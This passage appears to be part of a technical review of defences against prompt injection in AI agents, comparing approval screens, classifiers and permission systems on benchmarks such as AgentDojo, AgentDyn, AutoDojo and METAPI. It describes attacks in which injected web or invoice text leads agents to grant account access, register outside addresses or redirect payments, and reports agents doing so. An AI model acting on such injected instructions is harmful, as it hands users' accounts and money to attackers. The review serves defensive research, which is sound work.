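The second condition is fairly easy to meet for a payment, whose payee and amount are already readable. It is much harder to meet for a command that starts other programs. Weng built a prototype that analyses commands and marks any it cannot explain as uninspectable, so that the user at least knows there is a gap. On 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0% through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, and a user who saw that many warnings would probably soon ignore them. A longer list of trusted programs would reduce the warnings on normal use but let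 more misuse through. The prototype also assumes the third condition and the complete interception of the agent's actions, but implements neither.

Kodathala and colleagues tested a fuller design called ASU. A gateway on a separate machine creates an approval card from the tool call itself and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The user approves on her phone, which signs the exact call, and the gateway runs only the call it has stored. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack cases from AgentDojo, ASU prevented anyone from substituting another action after approval or reusing an approval.

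Another test, with 15 language models as the approvers, examined whether the card improves decisions. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to her boss, but the agent's call would also have sent a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the call when they saw the agent's own description, which omitted the copy, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Across the test, the card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

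These results support showing the exact action, but Kodathala and colleagues stress that they are not evidence about people. A model doesn't tire after 50 prompts, as a person might. When they simulated a human approver and had the agent send many requests, the agent still obtained an approval 45% to 60% of the time. Signing on a second device had no measurable benefit over an accurate confirmation screen on the agent's own machine, although it would matter if an attacker controlled that machine.

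Even an exact description of the call may not cover its effects. The working draft *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) reports that in 9 of 20 runs of Claude Code without any attack, an approved command did more than its text indicated because of automation already in the test project. The effect can also change between approval and execution, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. For example, a user approves an email to a mailing list, and somebody adds an outsider to the list before the assistant sends it.

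One remedy is to work out an action's effect in advance and ask about that. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes a trial run before approval. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the approver, again a language model, receives a report of what a command did, and the system keeps the result only if the approver allows it. This method suits changes to files better than payments, which nobody can try out first.

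*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the circumstances in which the user gave it. If she approves an invoice and her company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer counts and the software has to ask again.

A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the approval screen show the user's original restriction word for word, along with what the new action and earlier ones would achieve together. For example, if a user had told the assistant to keep salary data inside the company and it later tried to send an email, the screen would show that instruction and state that the email contains figures from the salary file the assistant read earlier.

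### When the agent answers the consent screen

A browser agent can also answer a request for approval in the user's place. Many services show a consent screen when another program asks for access to an account, and they treat a click from a signed-in browser as the account holder's decision, even though an agent operating that browser may have made the click.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) used simulated services to test agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but text on the page presented an access request as part of the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete pending setup tasks, and the page gave an outside address to receive billing events from the user's account.

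| Condition | Runs | Access granted or address registered |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Attack, written policy in the agent's instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Attack, check by the service | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless page, with or without the check | 92 | 0 |
| The user's task names the exact action, check by the service | 73 | 73 |

Hossen tested a written policy with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the consent screen. The policy stated that only the user's task could authorize access. On another version of the pages, which labelled the parties and used standard consent wording, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded under the same policy. A test with such labels can therefore make an instruction look much safer than it is.

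The service compares each request with the details in the user's task, which it receives before the agent opens any page. The agents still sent the request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. In another test, the user authorized access to one account and the page contained a request for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all 5 of its runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of its 8.

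The perfect score on authorized tasks doesn't show how well software would interpret ordinary requests, because the permitted details came either from Hossen's configuration or from a program that recognized two prepared forms of request. A real service would also have to identify when an agent was operating the browser and receive the task's details through a channel that web pages cannot influence.

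The simulated services did not require fresh proof of identity. A fingerprint check on the user's phone should keep the agent from approving access on its own, but the user might still approve it herself on the agent's advice. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service rejected the access request, the agent's final answer listed approving it as a next step.

Agents also give consent on their users' behalf when there is no attack. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how browser agents respond to cookie requests on test websites. Without instructions about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they gave an explicit answer (5,213 of 6,169). The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, mentions that some developers offer a logged-out mode as a precaution, in which the agent acts without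 the user's credentials. This protects the user's accounts but rules out tasks that require those credentials.

### Asking fewer questions

Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for changing that. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and Claude Code asks the user if the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks. Auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings files cannot turn it on, so someone who can edit those files cannot use them to remove the questions.

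The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use and missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic figures reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. This is a serious weakness in a system that decides when to ask, because ambiguous requests most need the user's answer.

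Another approach is to ask a person to approve the whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve prompts with little attention. That is plausible, but developers may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Plan approval also can't cover details that are unknown when the task begins, such as the account number or the bug report's reproduction steps. Xiang and colleagues propose asking questions early but do not test this.

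The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the user for confirmation during a task when the stakes are high or the user cannot undo the result. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes the exact threshold as an open problem. A sensible starting point for the payment assistant would be to pay without asking again when the user has asked it to pay this invoice, the account number is on file and the amount matches the bill. If the account number is new or has changed, the assistant would ask the user and require a fingerprint check. It could also ask about a payment that exceeds the daily limit instead of refusing it outright.

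## The strategies compared on the same tests

Most results so far come from each defence's own designers, who used different models and attacks. Several research groups have since run competing defences on the same tasks with the same model, which makes comparison easier. None of these shared tests includes signed permissions or human approval. The ranking of the other strategies depends heavily on the kind of task.

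### What AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and general office environments. An attack places an instruction in something the assistant reads, such as a web page or a bill. Software then checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a named file. The assistant can predict both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require planning during the work, so a defence that fixes the plan at the start loses little usefulness on this test. So does a defence that removes every outside instruction, because AgentDojo contains few useful instructions from third parties.

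*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to remove both advantages. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, projects on GitHub and everyday errands. Each requires the assistant to plan along the way and to read at least one helpful instruction. For example, a shop may ask for a one-time code that it has sent by email. To complete the purchase, the assistant has to follow the shop's instruction and open the inbox, although the user never mentioned email.

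| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | 20 | 33 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Li and colleagues paired every task with every attack goal in its group, which gives 20 × 9 + 20 × 9 + 20 × 10 = 560 attack cases. They also restricted where the attacker can write. On AgentDyn's web pages, the injected text is in an advertisement, which anyone can buy. In one AgentDojo case, by contrast, it is in the main text of a harmless person's website, where an outsider could not normally put it.

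### Results on AgentDyn

The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the assistant's model.

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (classifier) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Each task is worth 1.7 percentage points of benign utility, so PromptGuard2's apparent gain over no defence is only four tasks and may be due to chance. The large losses are much too big to be due to chance. No defence in the table both stopped most attacks and kept most of the assistant's usefulness.

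With spotlighting, the model still followed many injected instructions. PromptGuard2 missed many attacks, and when it did detect one, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the task needed. The assistant therefore completed only 20.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. PIGuard let few attacks succeed but also prevented nearly all the useful work, because it could not reliably distinguish a shop's request for a code from an injected instruction.

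Tool Filter usually withheld tools that became necessary later, and CaMeL's fixed program could not adapt. Li and colleagues selected only tasks that require new plans, which made CaMeL's score of zero almost inevitable. That score does not measure how CaMeL would perform in an application where most tasks are predictable.

Progent often chose the wrong permissions from the larger set of tools. These errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every tool the assistant still needed. DRIFT can approve steps outside its original plan, which probably explains why it completed more tasks than the other three systems that restrict tool calls. But it still depends on that plan, and the assistant lost nearly half of its benign utility under DRIFT. Some of DRIFT's designers also built AgentDyn, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

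Meta SecAlign 70B is itself a model, trained from Llama 3.3 70B to resist injection, so it needs a separate comparison. It completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. The original Llama completed 10.0% of tasks, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded. A model that completes so few tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so the small difference in attack success probably understates the effect of the training.

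### The limits of the AgentDyn results

The attacks all use one fixed, widely known template, and many newer models resist it without any defence. It succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack that Li and colleagues adapted by hand succeeded only slightly more often, at 5.6% and 3.0%. They concentrated on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on this template.

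The loss of utility persisted with the newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence and 16.7% with Progent, while attack success fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. A developer who expected only this attack would have little reason to accept that loss.

The set-up also excludes human approval. Assistants often stopped to ask for confirmation when something unexpected happened during a task, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking. The test could then run automatically, but a defence got no credit for asking the user at the right moment. CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT can all refer a doubtful action to a person, and might complete more tasks if somebody answered.

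### An adaptive attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed attack with one that adapts to the defence. A language model revises the injected text over six rounds, with only the number of successful attacks as feedback. The test came out in June and was revised in September. It uses three of AgentDojo's four workplaces, with 57 tasks and 389 attack cases, and all of AgentDyn.

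The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter is a language model trained to remove injected instructions from tool results, and ROPE checks whether sensitive arguments trace back to the user.

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: attack success, fixed → adaptive | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% | 46.7% | 51.1% → 59.1% |
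| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% → 46.8% | 36.7% | 48.2% → 55.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% → 28.0% | 25.0% | 6.6% → 14.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% → 33.4% | 41.7% | 21.4% → 36.6% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% → 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.6% → 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% → 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% → 2.9% |

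PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but failed against 28.0% of the adaptive ones. On the fixed attacks alone, it would rank level with CaMeL. Systems that restrict tool calls or their arguments did better against adaptive attacks, because rewording an attack doesn't give the assistant permission to make a payment. However, DRIFT's attack success rate more than doubled. Its isolator has to read outside text, so rewording can get an attack past it, as with a filter.

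In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to produce new text, even if an existing attack worked better. A real attacker could use whichever succeeded more often, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk. Even the higher figure may be too low, because doubling the number of rounds raised attack success against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%.

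ROPE changes the conclusion one would draw from the earlier AgentDyn results. With GPT-4o-mini, it kept nearly all of the assistant's benign utility and stopped most attacks. It doesn't have to predict which tools a task will need, which is probably an advantage when the steps are unknown in advance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, benign utility dropped more, from 36.7% to 25.0% on AgentDyn. Some of AutoDojo's designers also developed ROPE, so this result needs independent confirmation too.

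### How vague requests increase the risk

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user gives. Others name the action but leave details to a document, as in "pay the bill in the attached invoice". The vaguest requests leave even the choice of action to outside content, as when a user asks the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list.

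The table gives attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| What the user leaves open | Attack cases | No defence, fixed attack | PIGuard, adaptive attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| Details of the action | 238 | 63.9% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| The action itself | 24 | 87.5% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

This pattern makes sense because a different payment conflicts with the user's request if she has specified a payee and an amount. If she has asked the assistant to follow a to-do list, an extra payment on the list can look like part of the task.

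Progent doesn't show the same steady increase. For many of the vaguest requests, it initially permits only tools that read data, so the injected payment remains blocked. The legitimate actions on the list are also blocked unless Progent grants more permissions later.

The 87.5% figure calls for caution because its 24 cases come from only four tasks. The workplaces also differ. Of the 17 fully specified tasks, 13 involve travel, and no travel task is of the vaguest kind, so part of the difference may come from the setting instead of the request. AgentDyn has a larger sample, with 114 cases in the vaguest class. There, the fixed attack succeeded in 23.6%, 58.0% and 73.7% of cases, in the same order as the table. The pattern held for the shopping and GitHub tasks but not for everyday errands, where assistants tended to follow similar steps whatever the request.

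A user could make the invoice payment safer by typing the account number and amount herself, but then she would be doing much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

### Why Progent's results differ so much

Progent reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points with four of AutoDojo's five models, and by 10.6 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it reduced benign utility by about 47 points. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because a large gap also appeared when AutoDojo tested GPT-4o-mini on both benchmarks. With that model, Progent reduced completed tasks from 38 to 36 of 57 on AgentDojo, but from 28 to 4 of 60 on AgentDyn.

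AgentDyn's tasks are about twice as long, so a wrong permission has more chances to interrupt them. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If Progent has the same independent chance q of permitting each necessary step, the share of tasks that survive n steps is

qⁿ.

On AgentDojo, 36 of 38 tasks survived an average of about 3.5 steps, which implies a survival rate of about 98.5% per step. At that rate, about 25 of the 28 AgentDyn tasks should have survived 7.1 steps. Only 4 did, which implies a rate of about 76% per step. These figures are approximate because errors aren't independent and the 3.5-step average covers all of AgentDojo. Still, task length alone seems to explain little of the loss.

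The larger problem is probably that the necessary steps are harder to predict. A request to pay a bill in a named file makes clear which two tools the assistant needs. A purchase on AgentDyn may unexpectedly require an email tool, which Progent has to choose from a much larger set of tools. Developers should therefore test Progent on their own applications' tasks before relying on the AgentDojo result.

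### Tasks that depend on what the assistant finds

AgentDyn mainly tests whether a defence permits unexpected steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentPI, which tests attacks on the decisions an assistant makes from outside information. AgentPI covers five kinds of task, which the table applies to the payment assistant.

| What the task requires | Example | What an attack changes |
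|---|---|---|
| Using a tool the user named | Check the bank balance | The assistant transfers money instead |
| Reading a detail | Take the account number from the invoice | The account number |
| Choosing between two actions | Pay if the repair is finished | The evidence that it is finished |
| Making a calculation | Pay the lowest of three quotes | The result of the comparison |
| Following delegated instructions | Follow the payment instructions in the file | The file adds a command the user would not want |

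Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON, a defence that relies on additional model calls, reduced attack success to nearly zero when the attack used the wrong tool or exceeded the delegated instructions. They did much worse on the three kinds of attack that use the correct payment tool and get only the payee, the condition or the comparison wrong, because a check on the tool alone will not detect the error.

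Progent's benign utility fell below 30%. It took 79% of the time the undefended assistant needed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals, so a defence may be fast because it leaves the task unfinished. MELON took 192% of the undefended time, and Task Shield, which has a language model check actions against the user's goal, took 311%.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not handle tasks of this kind without human help. Progent was one of the 7 that could in principle, so its poor result suggests that being able to change permissions is not enough if a defence changes them badly. The test in *ARGUS* (2026) has a similar aim, with 40 tasks whose requests deliberately leave details for the assistant to find.

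### A newer test changes the ranking

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for identifying prompt injection based on the authority of whoever wrote the text. Suppose the heating engineer's invoice states a larger amount than the user expected. The engineer may decide what his own bill says, so under this rule the larger amount is not an injection, although it may be fraud. The same change is an injection if it comes from an unrelated email, whose sender has no authority over the bill. An instruction in the invoice to send the user's password to the engineer is also an injection, because it exceeds his authority. Under this rule, a test does not count it as a failure of the defence when the assistant follows a document that the user asked it to follow.

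METAPI adds attacks to existing tests of ordinary assistant tasks. AppWorld covers personal errands across several applications, and VitaBench covers customer service. The attacker revises the text for up to 12 rounds. The table gives results with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Defence | AppWorld: benign utility | AppWorld: attack success | VitaBench: benign utility | VitaBench: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
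| None | 82.5% | 50.0% | 96.0% | 45.9% |
| Repeated user request | 73.6% | 20.8% | 88.8% | 24.7% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 25.0% | 92.6% | 20.0% |
| DRIFT | 70.5% | 22.9% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.7% | 0% | Not compatible | Not compatible |

Far more attacks succeeded against spotlighting than against DRIFT in the AgentDyn table, but here spotlighting did about as well and kept more utility. The AppWorld percentages are consistent with a set of 48 attacks, of which 12 would have succeeded against spotlighting and 11 against DRIFT. Spotlighting also used fewer tokens on AppWorld, 1.09 times as many as the undefended assistant, compared with 1.82 times for DRIFT.

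This reversal is weaker evidence against checks outside the model than it appears. METAPI counts an attack as successful if the assistant requests the harmful tool call with the required arguments, even if the call doesn't run. If this includes calls that DRIFT then blocked, the test counts attacks that DRIFT stopped as successes. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero may partly reflect the researchers' difficulty delivering the attack text to it. Its 33.7% utility shows that its zero utility on AgentDyn doesn't hold for every realistic set of tasks.

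The newer attacks also suggest that recent models have not solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better than DeepSeek, but more than 20% of attacks on AppWorld still succeeded against each. Attacks that redirected an action the user wanted generally succeeded more often than those that added a new action. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in language tasks, where attack success against Meta SecAlign 70B rose from 3.2% to 36.7% when the attacker's goal resembled the correct answer. For the payment assistant, replacing the payee in an expected payment may therefore be more dangerous than requesting an unrelated transfer.

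### The strategies side by side

The first table lists what information each strategy uses, who or what makes the decision, and whether that decision can change with the user, the request or the stage of the task.

| Strategy | Information used | Who or what decides | User | Request | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and markers | The whole conversation, with outside text marked | The assistant's model | No | No | No |
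| Injection classifiers | Mainly the outside text | A separate model | No | No | No |
| Trained resistance | The whole conversation and its role tags | The assistant's model | No | No | No |
| Allow-lists and restricted accounts | The tool, address or account | Ordinary code | Only with separate accounts | No | No |
| Tool Filter | The request and the list of tools | A model selects the tools, and code enforces the selection | No | Yes | No |
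| Plans and data labels (CaMeL, FIDES) | The proposed call and the labels on its data | Ordinary code, with policies from the developer | Partly, through lists of permitted readers | CaMeL writes a new program for each request | FIDES can choose new steps, CaMeL only prepared branches |
| Signed permissions (Encrypted Prompt, AgentCap) | The permission and the proposed call | The issuer sets the permission, and code checks it | Yes | Yes, if the issuer can work out what it requires | Yes, with a new permission |
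| Permissions derived from the request (Progent, DRIFT, ToolFence) | The request, the tools and the proposed call, sometimes with tool results | A model writes the permissions, and code checks most calls | Only if the developer adds the user's rights | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | What the screen shows and what the person already knows | The user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A yes means that the strategy can take the difference into account, though it may do so incorrectly. The second table lists each strategy's costs and main weakness, and shows the strategy applied to the request "pay the bill in the attached invoice". Token costs are relative to an undefended assistant.

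| Strategy | Policy-writing effort | Delay or cost | Main failure | With the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and markers | Almost none | 9–22% more tokens in METAPI | The model can still follow injected text | It pays the bill, and perhaps a second one that hidden text requests |
| Injection classifiers | Little, apart from setting a threshold | An additional model, often a small one | They miss adapted attacks and remove useful instructions | They may remove "log in first to view your invoice" |
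| Trained resistance | None for the application developer | Training in advance, then little or no delay | Attacks that resemble the user's task | It may ignore a hidden second payment but accept a false account number |
| Allow-lists and restricted accounts | A list that somebody must keep current | Negligible | They treat authorized and unauthorized uses alike | They permit payment to a listed supplier even if the user wanted only a summary |
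| Tool Filter | None for each task | One additional model call at the start | It withholds tools that the task needs later | It permits any payment, but may withhold the email tool needed for a one-time code |
| Plans and data labels (CaMeL, FIDES) | High, with policies and labels for many tools | About 2.3–2.8 times the tokens for CaMeL | They block legitimate outside details, and CaMeL cannot make a new plan | They block the payment if the payee must come from a trusted source |
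| Signed permissions (Encrypted Prompt, AgentCap) | Rules for issuing the right permission | About 0.15 milliseconds per call to issue and verify AgentCap's token | A valid signature on a wrong or overly broad permission | They can stop a changed payee or amount, if the permission specifies both correctly |
| Permissions derived from the request (Progent, DRIFT, ToolFence) | Low for each task, because a model writes them | Additional model calls, with 1.4–1.8 times the tokens for DRIFT | Wrong permissions, especially in long tasks | They can limit payment to the account on the invoice, but a forged invoice may pass |
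| Human approval | Rules for when to ask and what to show | The user's time and attention | Habitual approval or an inaccurate screen | She can phone the engineer about a new account number, if she notices it |
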